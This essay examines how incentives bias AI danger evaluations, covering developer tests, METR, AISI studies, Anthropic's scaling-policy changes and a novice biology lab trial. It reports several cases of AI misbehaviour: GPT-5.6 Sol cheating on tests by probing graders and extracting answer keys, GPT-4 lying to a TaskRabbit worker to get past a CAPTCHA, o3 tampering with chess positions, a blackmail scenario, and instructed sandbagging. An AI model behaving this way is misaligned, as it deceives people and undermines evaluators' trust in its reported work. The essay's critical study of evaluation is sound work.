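A developer that wants to launch a model usually gains from a low estimate of its dangers. If that interest biases the estimate, the developer's scores should be lower than those of outsiders who test the same model. But a developer that merely skimps on testing will also get low scores, because too little elicitation can only lower them. A lower score from the developer is therefore weak evidence of bias until someone has worked out what else differed between the two tests.

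### Scores and verdicts in 2025

In early 2025, Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then its newest model, on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. It reported a score of 0.24, compared with 0.21 for the previous model. METR had already obtained 0.51 from that previous model on the same tasks. The 0.30 gap between the two teams' scores for the same model was ten times the improvement Anthropic measured between the two models.

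Anthropic cautioned that its scores and METR's were not directly comparable, but did not explain why. The number of attempts may be part of the reason. Anthropic allowed one per task, although it had earlier planned to allow ten. Ten seems more realistic for AI research, since a researcher can usually run several attempts and keep the best. If attempts account for the whole gap, the two teams measured different things, but that leaves open why Anthropic dropped its own plan. Either saving computing time or wanting a lower score would be enough to explain the change, and we can't tell from the scores which it was.

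Google DeepMind also counted only a single attempt at first, and reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability. When it later recalculated the score with several attempts allowed, the result was about 0.72. If the threshold had been 0.5, the first score would have put the model well below it and the second well above it. But DeepMind made the correction itself, which a company determined to look harmless would be unlikely to do, so the low first score looks more like the result of an unsettled method than of a motive to understate the model's ability.

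The companies were also vague about how they drew conclusions from test scores. OpenAI's o3 model came close to the maximum score on one of four reported biology tests and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, but did not say what results would show that they could already do so. The Frontier Model Forum suggests using human expert performance as the threshold, and by that standard these results could not rule the danger out. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool for long web investigations, solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. OpenAI still judged that its models did not succeed often enough to be dangerous, but did not say what success rate would be.

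Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests to support its view that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in biology and related fields, but it gave no human scores for comparison. The model's hacking scores were low enough to support the company's verdict on hacking. Writing about Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic warned that one biology benchmark had become too easy for a score to rule anything out. For its next models, it reported scores below the threshold on that benchmark and left out the warning.

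Weak testing is sometimes sensible. If a model is far below a threshold, a cheap test with a wide safety margin is enough to show this, and thorough elicitation would waste money. A company's motive for weak testing may become clearer as its models approach the threshold. A company that was only saving money would put in more effort there, where a company that wants reassurance has the most reason to hold back.

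At least once, OpenAI tested more thoroughly than usual. In its report on GPT-5, it explained that it had also run the biology tests on a version with more computing power because the standard version was near the threshold. In June 2025, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was already predicting that some successors of o3 would reach the company's high-risk level in biology (Fortune, 2025). His prediction doesn't fit well with an effort to hide how capable the models were becoming, though a warning about future models harms a company less than a finding about the one it is selling.

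### The GPT-4 biology study

OpenAI published enough detail about one early assessment for outsiders to argue about the statistics. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet, so each of the four arms had 25 people.

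Participants had five hours to answer five questions, one for each stage from choosing a biological threat to releasing it. Specialists at a biosecurity company, Gryphon Scientific, wrote the questions and scored the answers out of 10, without knowing who had used GPT-4. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness than experts without it. For students, the differences were 0.25 and 0.41. OpenAI found no clear effect on inventiveness, speed or how hard people found the work. It concluded that GPT-4 provided "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy and that none of the differences was statistically significant.

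The argument is about that last phrase. When there is no real effect, about one test in 20 will still appear significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so researchers who run many tests can expect some false positives. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. OpenAI tested five measures separately for each of five questions in two groups, which makes 50 tests. If it counted all of them, a result needed a p-value below 0.1% to be significant.

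A 0.1% significance threshold is very demanding for a study with 25 people in each arm. If GPT-4 had a real effect that a test at the 5% level would detect 80% of the time, the same test at the 0.1% level would detect it only about a quarter of the time. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that difference.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected that OpenAI had used the wrong test. The correction is meant for studies in which researchers try many hypotheses and report whichever one works, but OpenAI had one obvious question from the start, whether GPT-4 made people more accurate. In his view, the correction led OpenAI to under-report the risk, probably by accident. Walsh (2024) describes the same complaint as the core of the public criticism.

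Marcus is right about the main question, but some of his other arguments are weaker. He points out that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five questions, which would happen only once in 32 tries if each question were a coin toss. But the same 25 people answered all five questions, so a few unusually able participants could have skewed all five results in the same direction. He also notes that on one question, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached the score that OpenAI treated as concerning, compared with 1 of 25 without it. If GPT-4 made no difference, at least four of those five high scorers would still end up in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time.

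The words "at most" are harder to defend than the correction. OpenAI acknowledged that so small a study could detect only very large effects, so failing to detect an effect doesn't set an upper limit on its size. It also acknowledged that standard significance tests are designed to avoid false alarms, while in this field a missed danger may do far more harm. This anticipates much of Marcus's objection, but the headline didn't reflect it, and newspapers repeated the headline.

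It is unclear whether OpenAI chose the reassuring analysis because it was reassuring. Semafor relayed a suggestion from the technology site Gizmodo that the company wanted to calm worried policymakers, which is plausible but unproven. A statistician friend of Marcus thought that somebody working "robotically" might have done the same. Some of OpenAI's other choices should raise the measured uplift, and others should lower it. It gave the experts a special version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse dangerous questions, and it trained participants to get good answers, which should raise uplift. It also withheld browsing and data-analysis tools and made people work alone, which should lower it. Students had the ordinary version, and about 10% of their conversations included a refusal.

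If the company had wanted to hide the result, it would also have left out the footnote. Preregistering the main test would have settled the matter more easily than piecing together the evidence afterward. As it stands, the study is an example of weak analysis that happened to suit its principal.

### Three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Outside evaluators must also make scoring choices that can change a result substantially. In June 2026, METR published its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

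The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
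|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change a model's measured success rate. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two without cheating, fails three and cheats on five. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% if the tester drops those five tasks.

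Counting a cheat as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, when it may not have tried, so the low figure may be too low. Counting it as a success gives full credit to a model that only found the answer key. Finding the key shows skill at getting around controls, which may matter for some dangers, but not the skill the task was meant to measure. Dropping the cheats removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks. With the cheats dropped, the interval runs from under two working days to more than five working years.

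The lowest of the three figures is the most reassuring, and it puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model from a competitor. But it is hard to see a motive to reassure here, because METR got the figure by following an existing rule, published the other two next to it, and wrote that none of the three was a robust measurement.

Although its own measurement failed, METR still judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors at software and research, and that it did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post. METR reports that they checked only for confidential information and that it changed no conclusions, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion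 about risk that relied on private material.

### Days instead of weeks

Models score lower when testers run out of time, even if the testers don't choose a favourable rule. In July 2026 some testers said they now had far less time with a model before its release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared a single connection to the model with other testers, and its usage limits prevented large tests.

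AISI's results on token budgets suggest that limits on testers' time and access could matter a great deal. Staff time differs from tokens, but a tester with three days and a usage cap will be short of both. The evaluators who complain about these limits also have an interest, since they would want more time and better access even if accuracy didn't improve.

A company may cut testing time only because it is racing a competitor, without considering what the testers might find. The cuts would suggest incentive bias if companies shortened danger tests more than the tests they use in advertising, or made the largest cuts when a model was close to a threshold. Axios reports neither pattern. Researchers could still measure the effect of the lost time by repeating a rushed assessment after release, with the same model and several more weeks, and publishing the difference in results.

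Cost is a problem even for a tester with plenty of time. Leading models now score so highly on routine hacking tests that the scores no longer distinguish between them. A client asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, for a harder test built on serious unpublished software flaws. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that each flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000 and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran a model. One leading AI company suggested that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead.

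Testers also depend on companies' goodwill for access. "You have to stay on their good side," said Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, who attributed the short testing windows and limited access to this dependence. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues for testing during training instead of just before release, because a model with harmful goals could act on them before it is released. Earlier testing would also ease some of the launch-date pressure on testers.

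### Rewriting the thresholds

A company can also change an assessment's conclusion by moving the threshold, even if the score stays the same. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, tied each level of capability to a set of safeguards. If the company couldn't implement the safeguards in time, it was supposed to pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pause. It also turned the most demanding protections into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone.

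Williams and Freund compare the two versions of the policy in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for GovAI, a research organisation. The old policy had two thresholds for automating AI research. A model crossed the lower one if it could fully do the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, and the company then had to explain in writing how it had made the risks acceptable. The new policy keeps only the higher threshold, at which a model could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. A model that could replace every junior researcher but sped up progress by only 50% would have crossed the old lower threshold but doesn't cross the remaining one. The new version also removes radiological and nuclear weapons without explanation.

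Anthropic (2026) did give reasons for the overhaul as a whole. It said the thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because stronger models came out before such studies finished. Governments had moved slowly, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that if careful developers pause while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace.

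Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a higher threshold, because, as Williams and Freund explain, doing so would have triggered very expensive safeguards or even a pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, has described enormous pressure to find that its models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he doesn't think the company made an unreasonable call. The psychologists in the forensic experiment also believed that allegiance hadn't affected them, so his defense of the company's judgment is weaker evidence than his account of the pressure.

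This is unusually direct evidence that a principal's interest puts pressure on capability estimates. It comes from someone inside the company, although he was also arguing for the policy change that the pressure helped to justify. It includes no example of an estimate that came out too low.

If the old policy was biasing capability estimates downward, the new policy's lower stakes should have made Anthropic more willing to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. In September, Anthropic did judge that a model had reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. But the new policy may not have influenced this judgment, because Anthropic had been applying the safeguards required at that threshold as a precaution since May 2025, and its models had become much stronger since then.

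Anthropic changed the categories in its Responsible Scaling Policy when its leaders thought that its models might soon reach the higher levels. The American command in Vietnam similarly stopped counting the village militia just as new evidence was about to raise the count, but Anthropic announced its change and gave its reasons. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers nonetheless thought the company had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund first reacted negatively, then warmed to the new version because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep.

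They also warn that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. By July the company had revised the policy four more times, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Frequent revisions may well improve a policy, but they make it harder for outsiders to hold a model to a threshold that the company set before seeing the scores.

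### The system cards of September 2026

A system card is a developer's description of a model and its tests. The 2025 cards often did not make clear what would count as dangerous, though there has been some progress on this.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, defines its biology thresholds in words. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the higher one if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that the model had reached the first but not the second, "with some uncertainty". It also identifies which version of the model it used in each evaluation, including versions without safeguards, so readers can tell whether refusals might explain a low score.

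It is less clear what would have changed the verdict. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it can't yet say in much detail beforehand which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. A reader of the card can follow Anthropic's reasoning afterwards, but couldn't have used the policy to predict the verdict from the scores.

Anthropic tested how well a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests could run a campaign to influence people. It scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and the people in it were simulated. Both objections are reasonable, but simulated people would be just as poor a guide if the score had been low, so a fair tester has to be equally willing to call a low score inconclusive. Readers could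 check whether Anthropic does this by looking at how it treated low scores on similar tests. In the same card, Anthropic made a judgement against its own interest by raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents.

OpenAI's cards now give explicit conditions for at least one threshold. OpenAI rates a model Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra meets the threshold because it can find and exploit such flaws with the right tools and access. People could still argue about how many systems count as "many", but an outsider could at least try to test the claim.

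### Thrift, ignorance and motive

Cost and lack of time can explain a poor test better than they explain a missing threshold, because writing down what score would count as dangerous takes almost no money or time. Another innocent explanation for a missing threshold is that nobody knew where to set it. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it was not yet clear what level of extra access to information would be dangerous, and Anthropic made a similar complaint about ambiguity in 2026.

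Anthropic already knew the biology benchmark's weakness, so ignorance doesn't excuse how the company handled it in 2025. Motivated reasoning seems more likely here than in the other cases, though an oversight by a busy team would look the same. The RE-Bench gap and the GPT-4 study fit a motive about as well as they fit weak measurement, while DeepMind's rescoring and the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol look like measurement problems. None of these cases measures the size of the bias. The 0.30 gap on RE-Bench also reflects everything else that differed between the two teams.

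A better test would use the scores that companies publish to sell their models. Developers want high scores on coding benchmarks and may want low ones on hacking tests, though the two draw on many of the same skills. If a company gives its model ten attempts and a full set of tools on a coding benchmark, but one attempt and few tools on a hacking test, it can't claim that it doesn't know how to get the best out of the model. It could still say that doing the same for the hacking test was too expensive, but auditors could check that claim against the company's records of staff time and computing spent on each test.

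## Whether evaluators who look for danger find too much of it

Many outside evaluators entered the field thinking that AI was dangerous, so they may be biased towards finding danger, unlike a developer preparing a launch. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., July 2025), twelve researchers at AISI argued that this had already damaged testing for "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals that its developers don't want. They reviewed studies of scheming and compared them to attempts half a century earlier to teach apes to talk.

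### Apes, a horse and language models

In the 1960s Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe and taught her 132 signs of American Sign Language. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". Francine Patterson later reported that her gorilla, Koko, had learned more than 1,000 signs. The researchers lived with their animals, hoped for scientific fame, and wrote down the most impressive things they saw. They didn't calculate how often an ape that made thousands of signs would produce an apt combination by chance.

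Herbert Terrace, a psychologist who had started out just as hopeful, recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim. When he went through the recordings, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Decades earlier, a horse called Clever Hans had seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof but was responding to his trainer's breathing. After Terrace published his results, funding for ape-language research collapsed.

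Summerfield and colleagues think research on scheming has the same weaknesses. It relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, rarely defines what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had human intentions. They also suspect motivated reasoning. A small, close-knit group of people who expect extremely powerful AI soon wrote most of the papers, and as far as Summerfield and colleagues could tell, none of the main studies had gone through peer review.

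The comparison explains how honest researchers could fool themselves, but it doesn't measure how much this has biased anyone's estimate. People in a close-knit group may share a belief because the evidence convinced them all. These researchers weren't chosen for their gloomy views, as Team B's members were, although a field that attracts worried people may end up with a similar membership. The design of the studies is better evidence of bias, but Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that their criticisms don't apply to every paper and that scheming may be a real danger.

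### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Their best-known example comes from early 2023, when ARC Evals, which later became METR, tested how well GPT-4 could act on its own before OpenAI released it. The model needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, and it asked for help from a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. Boing Boing's *GPT 4 hires subcontractors to get around captcha* (2023) quotes the published account of the model's response. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then pretended to be blind. The *New York Times* later told the story in an article about how AI could destroy humanity.

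People who retell the story often leave out the researcher's role. According to Summerfield and colleagues, the researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because GPT-4 couldn't browse the web. They add that the prompts and transcript are not public, so outsiders can't tell what other hints the model got.

ARC Evals published a record of the test that shows another intervention. After the worker had helped once, the model ran into a second CAPTCHA and planned to delegate it to another copy of itself. The researcher replaced that step with one saying that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs but its TaskRabbit worker could. The human-written line appears in red in the record.

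GPT-4's own plan would probably have failed, since a second copy of the model would have been no better at the puzzle. The episode is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could have organised the job alone. It is better evidence that GPT-4 could write a plausible lie when one was useful, because the recorded hint was about whom to ask for help, not what to tell them.

How much a researcher's help matters depends on the threat. A hint at the crucial moment invalidates a test of whether a model can act without people, much as the trainers' cues invalidated the tests of Nim. But if the worry is a criminal using the model, the researcher's help counts as reasonable elicitation, because the criminal can supply hints too.

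Most of the exaggeration seems to have come from the retelling, since the evaluators marked the human contribution in their own record. Their later tests also don't fit the idea that they had overrated the product. *ARC Evals new report* describes testing both an early GPT-4 and the version that OpenAI launched, which completed three more tasks than the early one. An assessment of the early version alone would have underrated the model that the public received.

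### Which criticisms apply to capability tests

Summerfield and colleagues write mostly about propensity. One of their examples is a study in which researchers told models to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and the models did. This shows only that models follow instructions, not that they would underperform without being told to. The result is still useful to someone assessing capabilities, because it shows that a developer that wants a low score can get one by telling its model to fail selectively.

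In another study, by Anthropic, a model playing a company's assistant blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair in an email. The scenario put the model under heavy pressure and left it no other way to reach its goal, so the result is little evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in normal use. Summerfield and colleagues suggest testing such conflicts with a harmless cover story. Suppose a researcher tells a model to recommend one dessert but also tells it that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as often as other models wavered between finishing a task and shutting down, the wavering in the shutdown test is probably just a response to contradictory instructions.

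That control is essential for claims about what models tend to do, but it matters much less for claims about what they can do, because an attacker can write a contrived prompt. The argument over whether a model really "intends" or "pretends" also matters less for claims about capability, because a working exploit does the same damage either way.

Other criticisms apply fully to capability tests, because hidden help from a tester or a generous definition of success can inflate any score. In a study of models playing chess against a strong program, OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of games and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 8%. The study's definition of hacking also covered unexpected moves, because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also be playing badly. Someone who expects to find cheating is more likely to choose the first explanation,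 and the definition then allows bad chess to be counted as evidence of danger.

Summerfield and colleagues also reject the argument that researchers should accept weaker evidence of scheming because the consequences could be catastrophic. The earlier arithmetic on cautious decisions supports them, since a decision-maker can act on a small probability without anyone inflating it.

### What one demonstration can refute

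Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, finds the paper's core recommendations hard to argue with and points readers to a reply by Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote several of the studies the paper criticizes. Hubinger agrees with much of the criticism but thinks the need for controls depends on what a researcher is trying to establish.

A claim about a model's propensity needs controls, because a researcher can produce almost any tendency by asking for it. Hubinger thinks a single demonstration is sometimes enough to show a capability, if the feat is too sophisticated to be luck, though he warns that researchers can easily overrate what they have seen. Controls matter least in red-teaming, where testers search for failures. One violation refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules, however strange the circumstances. Hubinger counts the blackmail study as red-teaming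 and objects to the suggestion that its artificial set-up was hidden in an appendix.

His logic is sound when the question is whether a model has a capability at all, so a single success can refute a claim that it doesn't. The tester still has to show that the model did the work, which may mean repeating the test without a suspicious hint or checking whether the answer was available online. These checks are also controls, but they test the demonstration itself and don't require a second group.

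A demonstration shows that a behavior can occur, but it is much weaker evidence of how often it does. If a tester sees a behavior once in 100 independent runs, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 0.03% to 5.4%. If the tester doesn't report the number of runs, readers know only that the rate is above zero. Few people would claim that a model never breaks its rules, and the dispute is usually about how often it does, so a single case settles little. But Hubinger says he wants developers' reports to discuss every known kind of violation that users might have to deal with, and a single case is enough for that.

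It is also becoming easier to show, without staged scenarios, that models can behave dangerously. A year after *Lessons from a Chimp* appeared, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test. That incident does not establish how often models would do such things in ordinary use.

Demonstrations can't establish uplift because they don't compare people using the model with people working without it. A tester can show that a chatbot explains a laboratory method correctly and that a novice then carries it out, but the uplift is zero if the novice would have done as well with a textbook.

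### Attention as a reward for alarming results

The market for attention that Leicht describes could lead evaluators to produce too many dramatic demonstrations. He argues that journalists and readers distinguish at best between results showing that a model *could* do something (it happened at least once), that it *can* (more than 10% of the time) and that it *will* (more than 90%). An evaluator with a limited budget therefore has a reason to look for a frightening new ability instead of measuring how often a known one appears.

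Selective publication can inflate the reported rate of a dangerous behavior even if every team reports its results truthfully and makes no errors. Suppose many teams each run a model 50 times to look for a behavior that occurs in 1% of runs. About 40% of the teams will see it at least once. If only those teams publish, the average rate in their papers will be about 2.5%, two and a half times the true rate. Someone who reads all the papers won't discover this, because the teams that saw nothing didn't publish.

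Mayne reports that some AI safety researchers, particularly those who expect powerful AI soon, openly defend overstated "scary demos" because the demos bring money and talent into the field. He suspects they are right about the immediate effect, but he argues that funders and the public will eventually stop trusting the field, and that the new money goes to whichever threat was demonstrated and is slow to move elsewhere. He also objects that researchers can't tell whether a problem is getting better if their first measurement exaggerated it. If his account of his colleagues is accurate, some of the bias is a deliberate tactic rather than motivated reasoning, and better methods alone would not remove it.

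Leicht also worries about lost trust. If alarming test results mean that today's models are dangerous, he writes, then evaluators should demand that companies stop. If the results are only early signs of a trend, then reporting them dramatically gives people a reason to ignore later warnings. He wants each assessment to lead to a plain recommendation, anywhere from "release without limits" to "don't release", so that outsiders could later count the false alarms.

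Neither Leicht nor Mayne gives figures, but data could test the argument. If evaluators registered every assessment before starting, as medical researchers register trials, anyone could check whether alarming results were published more often than dull ones. Funders could check their own records to see whether teams that reported alarming results received more money the following year than similar teams that didn't. If the field published and funded both kinds of result equally, Leicht's explanation would have little support.

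### Novices in a laboratory

The effect of a comparison group is clearest in biology. In some early work, including a 2023 study by Soice and colleagues, people questioned chatbots about making dangerous pathogens, with no comparison group that had only the internet. Such a study can show that a chatbot provides worrying information, but not how much of it the same people would have found with a search engine. OpenAI's GPT-4 biology study did include an internet-only group, but participants gave written answers and did no lab work.

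The largest experiment to test hands-on work is the 153-person laboratory trial mentioned at the start, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited people around Boston with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave everyone a four-hour lesson in using AI. They then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

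Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone, without protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The tasks used harmless materials to imitate the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA and produced a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

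Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three tasks. A study with no internet-only group could have truthfully reported that novices with AI had completed a sequence of tasks resembling the production of a virus. Readers would probably have found that alarming, and could not have known that novices without AI did it about as often.

The cell-culture task, in which more participants succeeded, shows the same problem. Of the participants with AI, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it. An evaluator who looked only at the AI group might credit AI with all of its successes, but the comparison suggests that AI accounted for about a fifth of them. Even that share is uncertain, because the difference between the groups just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.059).

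An evaluator who wanted an alarming headline could still have found one. Among the 128 people who attended regularly, the cell-culture gap was wider, at 79.7% with AI against 62.5% without, and statistically significant. People with AI also finished that task about six days earlier, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps tracked. But Hong and colleagues had registered the main outcome before the trial began, so they led with that result, which showed no benefit.

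They later lowered the amount of virus that counted as success, because the materials they had supplied made the original target unrealistic, and replaced their planned statistical test with one better suited to small numbers. But they made both changes before learning who had used AI, so they couldn't have known which group would benefit.

The team had expected AI to more than double the success rate. In planning the trial, it assumed that 40.4% of people with AI would complete the three tasks, compared with 18.8% of those without. A separate group of biology experts and skilled forecasters also predicted more than a doubling, with 27% succeeding with AI and 12% without.

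Both predictions were also much too high for novices without AI, so part of the mistake was about how hard laboratory work is. The predictions are therefore not clear evidence that people who worry about AI overrate it. Hong and colleagues cite evidence that forecasters tend to overestimate the effects of many kinds of interventions. Researchers planning a trial also have a practical reason to assume a big effect, since detecting a smaller one would require more participants than they could afford. A better test of bias would compare the forecasts of people who were worried about AI with those of people who weren't, if the survey recorded their views.

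The trial's funders had mixed interests. They included the Frontier Model Forum, whose member companies might prefer to hear that their products are harmless, and Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks. Each had a representative on the advisory board, and Hong and colleagues consulted the funders about the design without giving them control over it. The trial can't show whether this arrangement made any difference, but the team had expected to find substantial uplift and still published a result without it.

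### Why the trial doesn't show that AI is safe

So few people finished the three tasks that chance could easily have decided which group came out ahead. If two more people with AI had succeeded, that group would have had the higher rate. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes both a large reduction and a large increase. The researchers calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

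Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If 20% of novices succeeded at a task using the internet, the central estimate with AI would be 28%, with an interval from about 15% to 52%. They estimated an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all.

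They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than one they had planned. It is still a better summary than "no significant difference", which many readers will take to mean no difference. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for these people and these models.

The participants also didn't use the models especially well. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, mistakes that a novice would struggle to notice. A trained biologist might catch them and get much more help from the same models, so the trial provides little evidence about the threat from a skilled team. The trial also left out buying equipment,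 setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project, and AI might help more with those steps than with the tasks tested, or less.

Most importantly, the trial tested old models. It ended in August 2025, and the newest models joined only in its final weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result to estimate the worst that leading models could do. An assessor who cites the result to reassure people about a 2026 model is claiming to rule out a dangerous capability based on a test of different models.

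The trial gives a reason to distrust high estimates of danger based on written tests. Models had already beaten experts on written biology tests, but anyone who inferred from those scores that novices using them would do far better in the laboratory would have been wrong in mid-2025. Even assessors with no interest in alarming people would make this mistake if they only wanted to save time, because written tests are quicker than laboratory trials.

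### Telling an automated evaluator what to find

An experiment at AISI came closer to varying the evaluator's goal directly. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether four models would sabotage research at an AI company where they were supposedly working as assistants. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ran the tests. It played the users, made up the results of the tested model's actions, and could go back and try a different approach if a conversation wasn't working.

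The usual instructions told this automated evaluator that its "ultimate goal as an auditor is to find misalignment" and described the bad behavior to look for. In a set of ordinary research tasks, these instructions sometimes led the evaluator to make a harmless task sound objectionable. For example, it turned a request to improve a model's mathematics into a request to train the model to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, and the tested models sometimes refused to help.

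The researchers therefore reran the ordinary tasks without the sentence about finding misalignment, and replaced the descriptions of bad behavior with a statement that the task was benign. Claude Sonnet 4.5, also one of the tested models, then refused less often, while a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often. An evaluator's instructions can evidently change the behavior it records, but here the change had no consistent direction.

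This is evidence about propensity, not capability, and it doesn't show that pressure to find danger produces false findings of sabotage. Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage by any model, even when the evaluator had been told to look for it. They also changed two parts of the instructions together, and only for the ordinary tasks, so nobody knows what less pressure would have done in the safety-research scenarios that mattered most. The evaluator was a model following a prompt, with no career or convictions to protect. It was more like an expert who has been told what the client hopes to hear than a researcher who sincerely expects to find danger.

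The scoring produced clearer false alarms. An automated grader read the conversations and flagged a small share of them as sabotage. People reviewed a sample of the flagged conversations and found that every one was a false positive, usually because the tested model had reasonably justified doing something less than ideal. If a grader wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations, it will flag about ten in a study of 500, even if no model attempted sabotage. A team that published the grader's count without checking it would have overstated the danger.

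Checking only the flagged cases has the opposite weakness, because reviewers can remove false alarms but can't find sabotage the grader missed. Evaluators could avoid favouring either answer by having people review a mix of flagged and unflagged conversations without knowing which were flagged.

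## Developers and governments that gain from declaring a system dangerous

Developers, like evaluators, can gain from alarming results. People have accused AI companies of using claims of danger as advertising since February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote unusually fluent text. OpenAI at first published only a small version because it worried that people would use the full one to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages. GPT-2 was already famous as the AI that was too dangerous to release by November, when OpenAI released the full model after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

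In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus points out that several people who worked on the GPT-2 announcement later moved to Anthropic, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He calls the pattern "scare, hype, release". But a sincerely cautious company that turned out to be wrong would have left the same record, so the GPT-2 case can't show whether the warning was hype or sincere caution.

### Claude Mythos Preview

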